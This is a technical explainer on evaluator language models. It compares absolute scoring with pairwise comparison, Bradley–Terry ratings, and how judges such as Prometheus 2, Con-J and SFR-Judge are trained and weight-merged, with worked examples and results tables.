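# Absolute Scoring and Pairwise Comparison in Evaluator Models That Write Feedback

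## Two ways for an evaluator model to give a verdict

An evaluator model, or judge, is a language model that assesses the answers of other language models. It reads a prompt and one or two answers, usually with a written criterion, and returns a verdict. In absolute scoring, the judge scores a single answer, most often with a whole number from 1 to 5. In pairwise comparison, it reads two answers to the same prompt and names the better one. Research papers also call absolute scoring direct assessment or pointwise evaluation, and often call pairwise comparison pairwise ranking. Developers use the verdicts to rank models and to train them. In training, the verdict becomes a reward signal, which is a number used to teach a model which of its answers to favour.

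Automatic metrics that predate evaluator models, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and phrases that an answer shares with a reference answer, so a good answer in different words scores poorly. Human graders avoid that mistake, but they are slow and expensive. Around 2023, researchers began prompting strong general models, especially OpenAI's GPT-4, to do the grading, and found that the models' verdicts correlated well with human ones.

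Relying on a proprietary judge has its own drawbacks. In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) point out that its owner does not disclose the training data, which hurts fairness and reproducibility, and that users have little control over the model and may find it expensive. Their alternative, Prometheus 2, is a pair of openly released judges built from the open models Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. Earlier open judges agreed less well with people, typically handled only one of the two formats, and tended to grade for general qualities such as helpfulness rather than criteria set by the user.

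### Inputs, feedback and verdict

Kim and colleagues define absolute scoring as a mapping from four inputs to two outputs:

(instruction, answer, reference answer, rubric) → (feedback, score from 1 to 5)

The instruction is the prompt that the answering model received. The reference answer gives the judge a good answer to measure against. The rubric states the criterion and describes what an answer must be like to earn each of the five scores. Pairwise comparison has a second answer among its inputs and a letter in place of the score:

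(instruction, answer A, answer B, reference answer, criterion) → (comparative feedback, A or B)

In pairwise comparison, the rubric contains only the criterion because there are no scores to describe. The feedback changes too. When Kim and colleagues had GPT-4 write comparative feedback for their training data, they told it to go straight to the similarities and differences between the two answers rather than examine each one separately.

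In both formats the feedback comes before the verdict. A language model generates text in order, with each piece depending on all the text before it, so feedback can influence the verdict only if it comes first. Kim and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which prompting a judge model for feedback before the score brought its scores closer to human ones. The researchers' own prompt has the model write the feedback, then a fixed marker, then the number or letter, so that a program can extract the verdict. Models not trained on data in this format often break it, and the researchers had to query them repeatedly until they produced a readable verdict.

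Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, trained a judge to compare answers to reasoning problems. It receives the prompt and two answers, but no reference answer, and writes a critique before choosing A or B. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, prompted general open models instead of training a specialised judge. These models scored answers from 1 to 7 and could declare a tie when comparing them.

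### One pair of answers, judged both ways

For example, an evaluator model might judge responses to the instruction "Explain to a ten-year-old why the sky is blue" by whether the explanation suits a reader of that age. Under the rubric, an explanation scores 5 if the child can follow and picture every step, 4 if the child can follow it despite one small weakness, and 3 if the child would not follow part of it.

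Answer A reads: "Sunlight contains many colours. Air knocks the blue part about much more than the red part, so blue light comes at you from all over the sky." Answer B reads: "Sunlight contains many colours. Blue has a shorter wavelength than red, so air scatters it more, and blue light comes at you from all over the sky."

| What the judge reads | Feedback | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Answer A alone | The words are plain and the steps come in order. A comparison with something the child has seen would have helped. | 4 |
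| Answer B alone | The answer is short and mostly plain. It leaves "wavelength" unexplained, but a child can follow the main point without it. | 4 |
| Both answers | Both give the same cause at about the same length. A has air knocking the light about, which a child can picture; B leans on a technical word that it does not explain. | A |

The scores show that both answers are good, but not that A is better. The comparison does show this, but its verdict would also be "A" if both answers were very bad and A was slightly less so.

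Raters of food, advertisements and school work faced this trade-off long before language models did. The psychologist L. L. Thurstone gave paired comparisons a statistical treatment in 1927, and the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published theirs in 1952. Bradley's later review, *Paired Comparisons*, lists food technology, marketing research and sport as the most notable applications. The usual argument for comparing is that people find it easier, and Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues tested this in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015). For each of seven tasks, they recruited 100 workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and randomly assigned each one to give numbers or to compare items in pairs. They then turned the numbers into comparisons and counted errors. Direct comparison produced fewer errors in all five tasks with a known right answer. The difference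 was large for the areas of circles (6% against 17%) but trivial for counting spelling mistakes (40% against 42%). For the other two tasks, which had no right answer, the researchers counted disagreements between workers. Comparing reduced disagreements about the relevance of search results and slightly increased them for advertising taglines. Comparing was faster in all seven tasks. It also removes the problem of lenient and harsh raters, since a rater who scores everything high still has to pick one of the two items. However, a comparison yields only one bit of information and doesn't show how good either item is.

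Shah and colleagues infer that people do not compare items by scoring each one in their heads and then subtracting. A language model may not resemble people in this, so the human results are only a reason to test both formats on judges.

### Turning scores into preferences, and comparisons into scores

A score-derived preference is found by comparing the scores of two answers. The answer with the higher score wins, and equal scores make a tie. This ignores the size of the gap, so scores of 5 and 1 give the same preference as scores of 4 and 3. It also produces many ties because there are only five possible scores, as in the example of the blue sky. Kim and colleagues count a score-derived preference as correct only if the answer that people chose has the higher score, so a tie counts as an error and lowers the measured accuracy.

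A finer score breaks most ties. Before a judge prints "4", it has assigned a probability to each possible score, and the expected score is the average of the scores weighted by those probabilities. Suppose that the judge gives answer A probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 for the scores 3, 4 and 5, and gives answer B 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1. It would most likely print a 4 for both. The expected scores differ:

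A: 0.1 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.2

B: 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.8

Tripathi and colleagues score answers this way. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, which is one reason they used open models as judges.

The opposite conversion needs many comparisons and an assumption about how they arise. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each item a single rating r and makes the chance of winning depend only on the difference between two ratings:

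P(A beats B) = σ(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in ratings into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal ratings give 0.5. If r_A = 1.2 and r_B = 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and A wins with probability 1 / (1 + 0.449), or about 69%. Thurstone's model has the same structure but uses the cumulative normal distribution instead of σ. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley–Terry model* (2023) collects the more notable arguments for the Bradley–Terry form, including a proof that, under plausible constraints, this form is the simplest model for such data by an explicit measure.

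In practice, the ratings are estimated from the verdicts. If A beats B in 75 of 100 comparisons, the odds are 3 to 1 and the best estimate of r_A − r_B is ln 3, about 1.10. If B beats C in 60 of 100, the best estimate of r_B − r_C is ln 1.5, about 0.41. Adding the two gives a gap of about 1.50 between A and C, which predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time, although nobody has compared them. With more items, the estimates no longer fit every pair exactly, so a program searches for the ratings that make all the observed verdicts most probable. The items may be single answers or whole models, each with its answers to many prompts.

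Unlike scores on a rubric, ratings obtained in this way are only relative. Adding 10 to every rating changes neither the differences between ratings nor the predictions, so the data determine the ratings only up to a shift. Shah and colleagues follow a common convention and make them sum to zero. A rating of 0.8 therefore places an answer relative to its competitors and does not translate into "4 out of 5" unless the comparisons include some answers of known quality. A chain of comparisons must also connect all the items, because unconnected groups have no common scale.

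Comparing every pair also takes more judgments than scoring each answer. Ten answers need ten scores, but they form 45 pairs, or 90 judgments if the judge sees each pair in both orders. Ratings can be estimated without comparing every pair, however. Shah and colleagues prove that, for a fixed number of comparisons, matching every item against one common opponent gives an error of the same order as spreading the comparisons over all pairs. Arranging the items in a line and comparing only neighbours gives a much larger error as the number of items grows.

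They also prove, for scores and comparisons with normally distributed noise, that the error in the estimated qualities shrinks at the same rate in both formats as judgments accumulate. The finer detail of a numerical score therefore gives no advantage that grows with the amount of data. Which format is more accurate depends on how noisy a single judgment is in each and how far apart the items are in quality. An earlier version of the work, *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014), recommends trying both formats on a few items whose true values are known, measuring the noise, and then choosing. This method suits a judge model as well as a crowd of workers, if the model's errors behave like random noise. If a judge consistently favours long answers, more judgments will not cancel the error in either format.

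### How researchers measure a judge

Researchers usually evaluate absolute scoring by the correlation between the judge's scores and a set of reference scores. Pearson's coefficient runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the two sets rise and fall together along a straight line. It ignores level and spread, so a judge that marks every answer one point below the human score still has a correlation of 1. Spearman's and Kendall's coefficients use only the order of the scores. Of the four scoring benchmarks in Kim and colleagues' tests, only FLASK includes scores by people. The others measure agreement with proprietary models such as GPT-4. When the researchers removed the reference answer on FLASK, the correlation with human scores fell from 0.555 to 0.411 for the larger Prometheus 2 model and from 0.679 to 0.616 for GPT-4. They supplied a reference answer in their main scoring tests but not in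 their comparison tests, so the judges had different information in the two settings.

The basic measure for pairwise comparison is accuracy on human preferences, the share of pairs in which the judge picks the answer that people picked. Random guessing gives 50% accuracy when there are no ties.

Neither figure measures whether a judge would repeat its verdict. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so the same prompt can produce different feedback and a different score each time. Kim and colleagues ran each scoring judge three times and computed Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if the scores are identical in every run and 0 if agreement is at chance level. A judge that makes the same mistake every time can still have a high alpha.

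A judge comparing two answers may favour one because of where it appears in the prompt. This is called position bias, and it cannot affect scores given to single answers. To detect it, Xu and colleagues show the judge each pair twice, swapping the answers the second time. Consistency is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the same answer both times. Position-consistent accuracy is the share in which it picks the better answer both times. A judge that always picks the first answer has a position-consistent accuracy of 0%, even though its ordinary accuracy is 50% if the better answer comes first half the time. A judge that guesses independently each time has a position-consistent accuracy of 25%, so a score of 40% can still be better than chance.

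If a judge prefers answer A to B and B to C, transitivity requires it to prefer A to C as well. If it prefers C to A instead, its preferences form a cycle, which no set of Bradley–Terry ratings can reproduce. High transitivity is easier to reach than it looks, because deciding each of the three pairs by coin toss avoids a cycle three times in four. Preferences derived from one fixed set of scores are always transitive because they follow the numerical order of the scores.

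## Training a judge for one format or for both

A judge learns to write feedback from examples that contain feedback, which are scarce. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Direct Judgement Preference Optimization* that human-labelled datasets typically contain only verdicts, because human critiques are expensive to collect. Developers usually have a language model write the feedback instead. The verdicts may come from people, a model or, as in the comparison data for Prometheus 2, scores converted into preferences.

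### The Feedback Collection

Prometheus, the predecessor of Prometheus 2, learned only absolute scoring. In *Prometheus*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) produced its training data, the Feedback Collection, mostly by prompting GPT-4. They wrote 50 rubrics, showed GPT-4 four of them at a time and asked it for a new one. They also had it paraphrase the new rubrics so that the training data would express the same criterion in different words. After ten rounds, they had 1,000 rubrics in total.

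GPT-4 then wrote 20 instructions to suit each rubric, or 20,000 in all. (A rubric about whether a message is formal enough to send to one's boss does not suit a math problem.) For each instruction it wrote five answers with feedback, one for each score from 1 to 5, for a total of 100,000. It also wrote a second answer worth 5 for each instruction, to serve as the reference answer.

In this procedure, the prompt named a score and GPT-4 wrote an answer to match it, rather than grading a finished answer. For the question about the blue sky, the researchers would have requested one explanation that a ten-year-old could follow completely, another with one small weakness, and so on down to a score of 1. Each label records the quality that the prompt asked for, so an answer that turned out better than requested keeps its low score. This method gave the researchers exactly 20,000 answers at each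 score, so a judge cannot do well in training by favouring a common score. They also aimed for similar lengths at every score, to keep the judge from using length as a clue.

The researchers trained Prometheus by supervised fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's parameters to make the example text more probable. They started from the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta. To test the feedback, they asked crowd workers which of two critiques of an answer was better. The workers preferred Prometheus's critique to GPT-4's in 58.67% of cases and to GPT-3.5's in 79.57%. Only three workers compared each pair of models, but the result suggests that a small model can learn to write critiques that people like as much as those of its teacher, GPT-4.

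### The Preference Collection

For Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues built comparison data from the same material. Five answers to an instruction form ten pairs, so 20,000 instructions give 200,000 comparisons. In each pair, the answer with the higher existing score wins. The researchers kept the criteria, instructions and reference answers, and had GPT-4 write new feedback comparing the two answers. The correct verdict is "A" in half of the comparisons and "B" in the other half, so position doesn't predict the winner.

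The preference labels in the Preference Collection are thus derived from scores. They add no new information about which answer is better, and a wrong score can cause errors in all four comparisons that include that answer. Because every instruction has one answer per score, there are no ties or cycles. Of the ten pairs, four are one point apart, three are two points apart, two are three points apart and one is four points apart. The collection never pairs two answers that both deserve a 4, such as the two explanations of the blue sky, although comparison is most useful for such pairs.

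GPT-4 also received the winner before it wrote the feedback. Its instructions were to explain why that answer was better, draw on the reference answer without mentioning it, and state the verdict only at the end. The resulting text reads like reasoning that leads to a verdict, although GPT-4 wrote it to justify one it had been given. The trained judge has to choose the winner itself.

Five annotators with a background in language processing checked 200 comparisons, each with a different instruction. They found the new feedback coherent with the verdict in 99.5% of cases and suited to the criterion in 98.5%. They preferred it to the two original single-answer critiques joined together in 88% of cases. The 99.5% figure is unsurprising, since GPT-4 had the verdict in its prompt. The 88% figure is better evidence that comparative feedback contains something that two separate critiques lack. The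 annotators did not report which answer they thought was better, so the check did not test the inherited labels.

### Judges trained only to compare

Single-format training uses only one of these two kinds of data. PandaLM, an early pairwise example, chooses between two answers and explains its choice. According to Wang and colleagues, its developers fine-tuned it on judgments by GPT-3.5. A judge trained on another model's judgments also learns that model's mistakes. Training on human preferences avoids that problem, but the preferences come without written feedback for the judge to imitate.

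Ye, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalar Reward Model*, found a way to use them. Their judge, Con-J, learns from written judgments that the model itself produces, and human preferences serve only to sort those judgments into correct and incorrect ones. The procedure has three steps:

1. The model reads a prompt and two answers and writes eight judgments, each with a rationale followed by a choice. Sometimes all eight favour the same answer. The researchers therefore also tell the model that one answer is better and ask for a judgment to fit, then do the same for the other answer.
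2. A program compares each choice with the human label and pairs correct judgments with incorrect ones.
3. The model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the correct judgment more probable relative to the incorrect one.

DPO starts with two copies of the model. One copy, π, changes during training, and the other, π₀, stays fixed as a reference. For a correct judgment j⁺ and an incorrect judgment j⁻ of the same two answers, the method computes

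P(j⁺ beats j⁻) = σ( β [ ln(π(j⁺)/π₀(j⁺)) − ln(π(j⁻)/π₀(j⁻)) ] )

where π(j) is the probability that the model writes the judgment j, and β is a constant that controls how strongly the training keeps π close to π₀. Training minimises −ln P. At the start the two copies are identical, so both logarithms are 0, P is 0.5 and −ln P is about 0.69. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that training raises the log-probability of the correct judgment by 2 and lowers that of the incorrect one by 3. The bracket then equals 5, P is σ(0.5), or about 0.62, and −ln P falls to about 0.47. The formula has the form of the Bradley–Terry model, but the competitors are two written judgments rather than the two answers that they assess.

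Ye and colleagues argue that imitating correct judgments is not enough. The judgment "Answer 1 has logical errors, so answer 2 is better" can be correct for one pair of answers, and the same sentence with the numbers swapped can be correct for another. The two versions share almost all their words, so a model can learn the common wording without learning when each version applies. Training on contrasting judgments of the same pair emphasizes the difference between them. The researchers tested this with Qwen2-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on their own human-labelled data for creative writing, mathematics and code. The table gives the accuracy of each variant in percent.

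| Variant of Con-J | Writing | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 53.6 | 63.4 | 61.7 |
| Imitation of correct judgments only | 54.6 | 64.2 | 63.5 |
| DPO without the hinted judgments | 61.3 | 77.4 | 68.2 |
| Full method | 72.4 | 85.0 | 70.1 |

Imitation gained less than two points in each domain, while the full method gained between 8 and 22. The model was copying its own judgments here, whereas Prometheus copied GPT-4's, so this result does not show that imitation fails in general.

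The human labels supervise only the choice, not the rationale. Ye and colleagues had GPT-4o grade the rationales at five stages of training, and found that as accuracy rose, the rationales became more correct but less consistent with the choices that followed them. In one case, the problem was to find how many metres of line soldiers must build on each of the last two days. One answer gave 700 because of an arithmetic error, and the other correctly gave 475. Con-J chose the correct answer, but its rationale described the wrong one as accurate and didn't mention the error.

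Writing rationales still helped when the training data contained a misleading pattern. The researchers planted one, such as making correct answers longer, and reversed it in the test data. Con-J did better than a version that gave only a choice, as long as the pattern affected enough of the training data. On the unmodified test data, the two versions did about equally well.

Later work varies the training method. *Think-J* (2025) addresses the same problem, that preference data contain labels but no reasoning, with a DPO-style offline method and an online method that trains the judge by reinforcement learning.

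### Judges trained on both formats together

In joint training, one model learns from a single set of scoring and comparison examples. Auto-J, a 13-billion-parameter judge from 2023, is an early example. Its developers used more varied data than PandaLM's and had GPT-4 write the explanations. According to Wang and colleagues, the developers sampled judgments from GPT-4, kept those whose verdict matched the recorded label, and fine-tuned the judge to imitate them.

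Auto-J accepts both formats, but it did better at pairwise comparison when Kim and colleagues tested it on HHH Alignment, a set of 221 human-labelled pairs of answers about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. When Auto-J compared the two answers directly, it picked the one people preferred in 75.6% of pairs. When it scored them separately, it gave the preferred answer the higher score in only 46.6% of pairs, although ties must account for part of the shortfall.

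Wang and colleagues at Salesforce trained a family of judges, SFR-Judge, on a much larger scale, with models of 8, 12 and 70 billion parameters. The judges learn to score single answers, to compare two answers, and to say "yes" or "no" to whether an answer meets a requirement. The researchers made 680,000 preference pairs of three kinds for DPO training, using 22 datasets, 17 of them labelled by people. As with Con-J, each pair consists of a preferred and a rejected output of the judge.

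Seventy per cent of the pairs contain critiques. A teacher model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, wrote 20 judgments of each example, and those whose verdict matched the label became the preferred outputs. Another 15% are the same kind of pair with the critique removed, because only a few words in a long judgment determine the verdict and the researchers wanted the training to target those words directly. The last 15% train the judge on a task called response deduction, in which it reads a correct judgment and reconstructs the answer or answers being judged. The original answers are preferred, and reconstructions by a smaller model are rejected. The researchers also added an imitation term to the DPO objective to make the preferred outputs more probable in absolute terms, as well as relative to the rejected ones.

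The evaluation of SFR-Judge and several other judges used seven benchmarks for comparison, four for scoring and two for yes-or-no verdicts. The table shows each judge's averages.

| Judge | Comparison (accuracy) | Scoring (Pearson correlation) | Yes or no (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFR-Judge, 70B | 84.3% | 0.76 | 85.6% |
| SFR-Judge, 12B | 81.5% | 0.70 | 84.1% |
| SFR-Judge, 8B | 80.9% | 0.68 | 85.4% |
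| GPT-4o, prompted | 76.8% | 0.75 | 85.5% |
| Self-taught evaluator, 70B (comparison only) | 82.3% | – | – |
| Con-J, 7B (comparison only) | 75.5% | – | – |
| Themis, 8B (scoring only) | – | 0.62 | 49.3% |
| Prometheus 2, 8x7B | 69.9% | 0.63 | 77.8% |
| Auto-J, 13B | 65.6% | 0.37 | 43.9% |

The largest SFR-Judge leads in every column, but some of the averages make it look better than it is. Its training data include the Prometheus data, and the averages include the two test sets built in the same way, where it reaches 96.3% for pairwise comparison and a correlation of 0.93 for scoring. Most of the scoring results also measure agreement with GPT-4. On the two benchmarks with human scores, the largest SFR-Judge has correlations of 0.65 and 0.66, against 0.65 and 0.69 for GPT-4o. On six of the seven pairwise benchmarks, the researchers ran every judge with the responses in both orders and reported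 its better result.

The self-taught evaluator, which can only compare, is the most useful comparison for SFR-Judge because both started from Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters. SFR-Judge beats it by two points, so learning three tasks at once did not prevent a judge from matching a specialist. It is harder to tell whether the extra tasks helped, because the two judges also differ in training data and procedure. Judges trained for only one or two formats can do poorly on others. Auto-J and the smaller Prometheus 2 model (43.6%) score below 50% on yes-or-no judgments, which they were not trained to make. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that open judges trained in one or two formats lose the flexibility to use others, such as a scale from 1 to 10 or a ranking of five answers.

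Wang and colleagues also trained versions of the 8B judge with parts of the method removed. The average results for comparison and scoring were:

| Version of the 8B judge | Comparison | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 71.3% | 0.55 |
| Imitation only | 73.2% | 0.66 |
| Without verdict-only pairs | 76.3% | 0.68 |
| Without response deduction | 80.3% | 0.70 |
| Full method | 80.9% | 0.68 |

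Imitation alone produced most of the improvement in scoring but only about a fifth of the improvement in comparison. This fits Ye and colleagues' finding that imitation did little for a comparison judge. Their explanation may apply here too, because opposite verdicts on a pair can share nearly all their wording, while feedback for a score of 1 usually differs much more from feedback for a score of 5. The experiment varied the kinds of preference pair but always used scoring and comparison data together, so it cannot show how learning one format affects the other. On that question, Wang and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding scoring data improved a judge's comparisons.

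Feedback at the time of judging also matters more for scoring than for comparison. SFR-Judge was trained to give verdicts alone as well as with critiques, so the researchers could ask it to skip the critique. Its average correlation in scoring then fell by 0.07 to 0.10, depending on model size, while its accuracy in comparison fell by less than one point. They suggest that a second answer gives the judge context that it must otherwise supply through its own reasoning.

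The choice of rejected judgments also mattered. In an early experiment, the researchers took the incorrect judgments either from the 70B teacher, which also wrote the correct ones, or from a weaker 8B model. Using the weaker model's mistakes lowered accuracy in pairwise comparison from 78.8% to 77.6%, and the share of verdicts that stayed the same when the responses were reordered from 85.9% to 80.7%. A strong model's mistakes are probably harder to tell from correct judgments, so the judge can't rely on fluency alone. In *FairJudge* (2026), a stronger teacher supplies the preferred judgment, and the judge in training or a weaker model supplies the rejected one. This could have the same weakness if the gap between the two models is large.

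### A multilingual successor to Prometheus 2

*M-Prometheus* (Pombal, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) extended the Prometheus data beyond English. An earlier multilingual judge, Hercule, was trained on translations of the Feedback Collection and can only do absolute scoring. The M-Prometheus models can also do pairwise comparison. They have 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters and are based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

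Its training data combine the Feedback and Preference Collections with new examples in French, Portuguese, Greek, Chinese and Hindi. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the new examples from the original rubrics, again producing one answer for each score. Each language has 10,000 scoring examples and 10,000 comparisons, with the comparison labels again taken from the scores. The comparisons use five of the ten possible pairs, matching the answer worth 5 with each of the others and the answer worth 4 with the answer worth 2. Only one of these pairs is a single point apart, so the comparisons should be easier on average than those in the Preference Collection. The researchers also added 80,000 scored translations, and left out the reference answer in half of the new scoring examples so that the judge would learn to do without one.

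To study the effect of the starting model, Pombal and colleagues trained four models on the English data of Prometheus 2. For simplicity, they trained each model on both formats together instead of merging separately trained judges, as Prometheus 2 does. This training barely changed Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in pairwise comparison, which went from 78.0% to 78.2% on a translated benchmark in 23 languages and from 78.2% to 77.7% on the English original. It had a larger effect on the model's scoring of literary translations, where rank correlation with human judgments rose from 0.18 to 0.28. Adding scored translations to the training data raised the correlation to 0.42.

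The two formats were tested on different tasks here, so the contrast is only suggestive, but it agrees with the results for the largest SFR-Judge. That judge's starting model was already good at comparison, reaching between 80.8% and 82.1% with the researchers' own prompts, and training raised this to 84.3%. In scoring, training raised the average correlation from 0.67 to 0.76. A strong general model may therefore need judge training more for scoring than for comparison.

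The starting model affected pairwise comparison more than the training did. With the same data and method, a judge built on Mistral-7B, the base of the smaller Prometheus 2 model, reached 64.5% on the translated benchmark, nearly 14 points below the one built on Qwen2.5-7B. This gap is wider than most of the differences that developers attribute to their judges' training methods. SFR-Judge, M-Prometheus and Prometheus 2 started from different models, so their results cannot show which method is best. A fair test has to keep the starting model and the data the same and change only how the judge learns the two formats.

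## Merging a scoring model with a comparing model in Prometheus 2

When developing Prometheus 2, Kim and colleagues compared single-format training, joint training and weight merging, which combines the parameters of two separately trained models without further training. Merging gave the best average in both formats and with both starting models. Its advantage was large in scoring, but close to zero in pairwise comparison for the smaller model. Some of the paper's figures and formulas conflict.

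### The recipe

For each evaluator, the researchers started with two copies of a general chat model, Mistral-7B-Instruct for the smaller evaluator and Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct for the larger. They fine-tuned one copy on the 100,000 scored answers of the Feedback Collection and the other on the 200,000 comparisons of the Preference Collection, going through each dataset once. They then combined the two fine-tuned copies, parameter by parameter, into one model of the original size.

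The simplest way to combine them is a weighted average, called linear merging. If θ_d stands for the parameters of the scoring model (d for direct assessment) and θ_p for those of the comparing model, the merged model is

θ = αθ_d + (1 − α)θ_p

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Setting α to 1 gives back the scoring model, and setting it to 0 gives back the comparing model. Kim and colleagues used 0.5.

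Suppose one weight was 0.50 in the starting model, rose to 0.56 in the scoring model and fell to 0.46 in the comparing model. With α at 0.5, the merged weight is 0.5 × 0.56 + 0.5 × 0.46 = 0.51. With α at 0.3, which counts the comparing model more heavily, it is 0.3 × 0.56 + 0.7 × 0.46 = 0.49. A program repeats this calculation for each of the roughly seven billion weights, without training data.

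Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks usually produces nonsense, because the networks can store the same skill in different arrangements of weights. Two copies fine-tuned from one model tend to stay close enough that every point on the straight line between them is also a working model, a property called linear mode connectivity. *Enough is as good as a feast* (2026) lists this property among the theoretical explanations for why merging works, and adds that existing analyses deal almost entirely with models trained by supervised fine-tuning. Prometheus 2 was trained this way, but merging is less well understood for judges trained by reinforcement learning, like the online version of Think-J.

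The prompt has to determine whether the merged judge scores a single response or compares two, because the model has no internal switch between formats. The page for the released 7B model, prometheus-eval's *prometheus 7b v2.0*, supplies a separate prompt for each format.

Merging saves little in training, since the two specialists together train on the same 300,000 examples as a jointly trained judge would. The merged model takes no more compute to run than either specialist. The researchers fine-tuned the two sizes differently, however. For Mixtral, they used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones, here in the attention and output layers. Their listed settings for the 7B model include no such restriction. Any difference between the two judges could therefore come from the training method as well as size.

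### Task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

Merging methods have multiplied since 2022, and *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) surveys them. Several methods work on the changes that fine-tuning made to the weights rather than on the finished weights. These changes, called task vectors, are θ_d − θ₀ and θ_p − θ₀, where θ₀ is the starting model. For the weight in the example, they are +0.06 and −0.04.

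Task arithmetic multiplies each task vector by a chosen coefficient and adds the results to the starting model. The coefficients need not sum to 1. If both equal 1, the weight becomes 0.50 + 0.06 − 0.04 = 0.52.

TIES is meant to keep the two models' changes from cancelling each other. It first trims each task vector by setting its smallest changes to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the sign, positive or negative, with the larger total change and averages only the changes with that sign. In the example, +0.06 outweighs −0.04, so TIES discards the negative change. If it adds the remaining change in full, the merged weight is 0.56, the same as in the scoring model.

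DARE drops a random share p of the changes and multiplies the rest by 1/(1 − p), which keeps the expected size of each change the same. With p at 0.1, the change of +0.06 has a 10% chance of becoming 0 and a 90% chance of becoming 0.06/0.9, or about 0.067, so its average is still 0.06. The method assumes that many of the changes made in fine-tuning are redundant, so a model can lose some without losing the skill. With fewer changes left in each, the task vectors interfere with each other less often. DARE-linear then combines them by weighted averaging, and DARE-TIES also elects signs.

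Kim and colleagues tried six methods on the 7B model. Slerp, the only one not yet described, moves along an arc instead of a straight line between the two sets of weights. The table gives the average Pearson correlation over four scoring benchmarks and the average accuracy over four comparison benchmarks.

| Merging method | Scoring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| DARE-linear | 0.660 | 78.44% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.655 | 78.55% |
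| Linear | 0.652 | 78.06% |
| Slerp | 0.649 | 77.44% |
| TIES | 0.614 | 78.56% |
| Task arithmetic | 0.582 | 78.93% |

The choice of merging method mattered mainly for scoring. Comparison accuracy varied by only 1.5 points across methods, and task arithmetic, the worst method for scoring, was the best for comparison. The researchers chose DARE-linear because it had the highest overall average. That average includes only one of the four scoring benchmarks, Feedback Bench, which they built in the same way as the training data, but DARE-linear still ranks first when all four are included.

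This ranking may not apply to other models. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) merged general models rather than judges, and found that task arithmetic improved steadily as more models were merged, while TIES stayed close to the starting model's performance. Kim and colleagues always merged two models, and these results suggest that task arithmetic helps least when so few are merged.

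The paper's formula for task arithmetic uses α and 1 − α as the two coefficients. These sum to 1, so the starting model cancels out:

θ₀ + α(θ_d − θ₀) + (1 − α)(θ_p − θ₀)

= θ₀ − αθ₀ − (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ_d + (1 − α)θ_p

= αθ_d + (1 − α)θ_p

This is linear merging. Two methods with the same formula and the same α must produce the same model, but the table shows a gap of 0.07 in scoring. Kim and colleagues also report that their task-arithmetic judge often gave invalid verdicts, such as a number when the prompt called for a letter, and they don't mention this problem with linear merging. Most likely, the software used coefficients that didn't sum to 1. If it added both changes in full, the example weight would be 0.52 instead of 0.51, and such small differences across billions of weights could explain the worse scoring.

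The recipe for the larger judge is uncertain for a similar reason. Its settings list a p of 0.1 and a lambda of 1.95, but the paper does not define lambda. In merging software, lambda usually multiplies the combined change. If it does so here and the two models have equal weights of 0.5, each contributes 97.5% of its change. The larger Prometheus 2 would then be close to the sum of the two task vectors rather than their average, and rebuilding it from the formula for linear merging would produce a different model.

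### Merging against joint training

The main experiment compares the training methods on three scoring benchmarks and three sets of human preferences. The scoring figures below are average correlations with GPT-4's scores, and the comparison figures are average accuracies. "Single format" means the scoring specialist in the scoring columns and the comparing specialist in the comparison columns.

| Training method | Scoring, 7B | Comparison, 7B | Scoring, 8x7B | Comparison, 8x7B |
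|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompting) | 0.417 | 64.06% | 0.541 | 74.56% |
| Single format | 0.539 | 72.61% | 0.625 | 75.36% |
| Joint training | 0.485 | 73.06% | 0.595 | 75.29% |
| Weight merging | 0.624 | 73.50% | 0.670 | 79.15% |

Joint training barely changed the judges' accuracy at pairwise comparison, but it made them worse at scoring than models trained only to score, by 0.054 for the smaller model and 0.030 for the larger. Kim and colleagues call this negative task transfer, meaning that learning one task harms performance on another.

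The harm from joint training may depend on how the two kinds of data are mixed. The Preference Collection has twice as many examples as the Feedback Collection, so training a judge on all of both uses two comparisons for every score. Merging with α at 0.5 gives the specialists equal weight regardless of dataset size. The researchers report one joint run for each starting model and no attempt to balance the mixture, so a better-balanced joint judge might lose less in scoring. SFR-Judge, which learned both formats together by a different method, slightly outperformed a comparison specialist of the same size and origin.

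In scoring, the merged 7B model beat the jointly trained model by 0.139 and the scoring specialist by 0.085. For the 8x7B model, the margins were 0.075 and 0.045. The improvement over the specialists came from two of the three benchmarks, Vicuna Bench and FLASK. On MT Bench, the merged 7B model was slightly worse than the specialist (0.548 against 0.561), and the merged 8x7B model was about level with it (0.665 against 0.664).

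For comparison, the 7B model gained only 0.44 points over joint training, but the average conceals larger changes on the separate test sets:

| Human preferences | Joint, 7B | Merged, 7B | Joint, 8x7B | Merged, 8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HHH Alignment | 80.09% | 74.66% | 82.35% | 85.52% |
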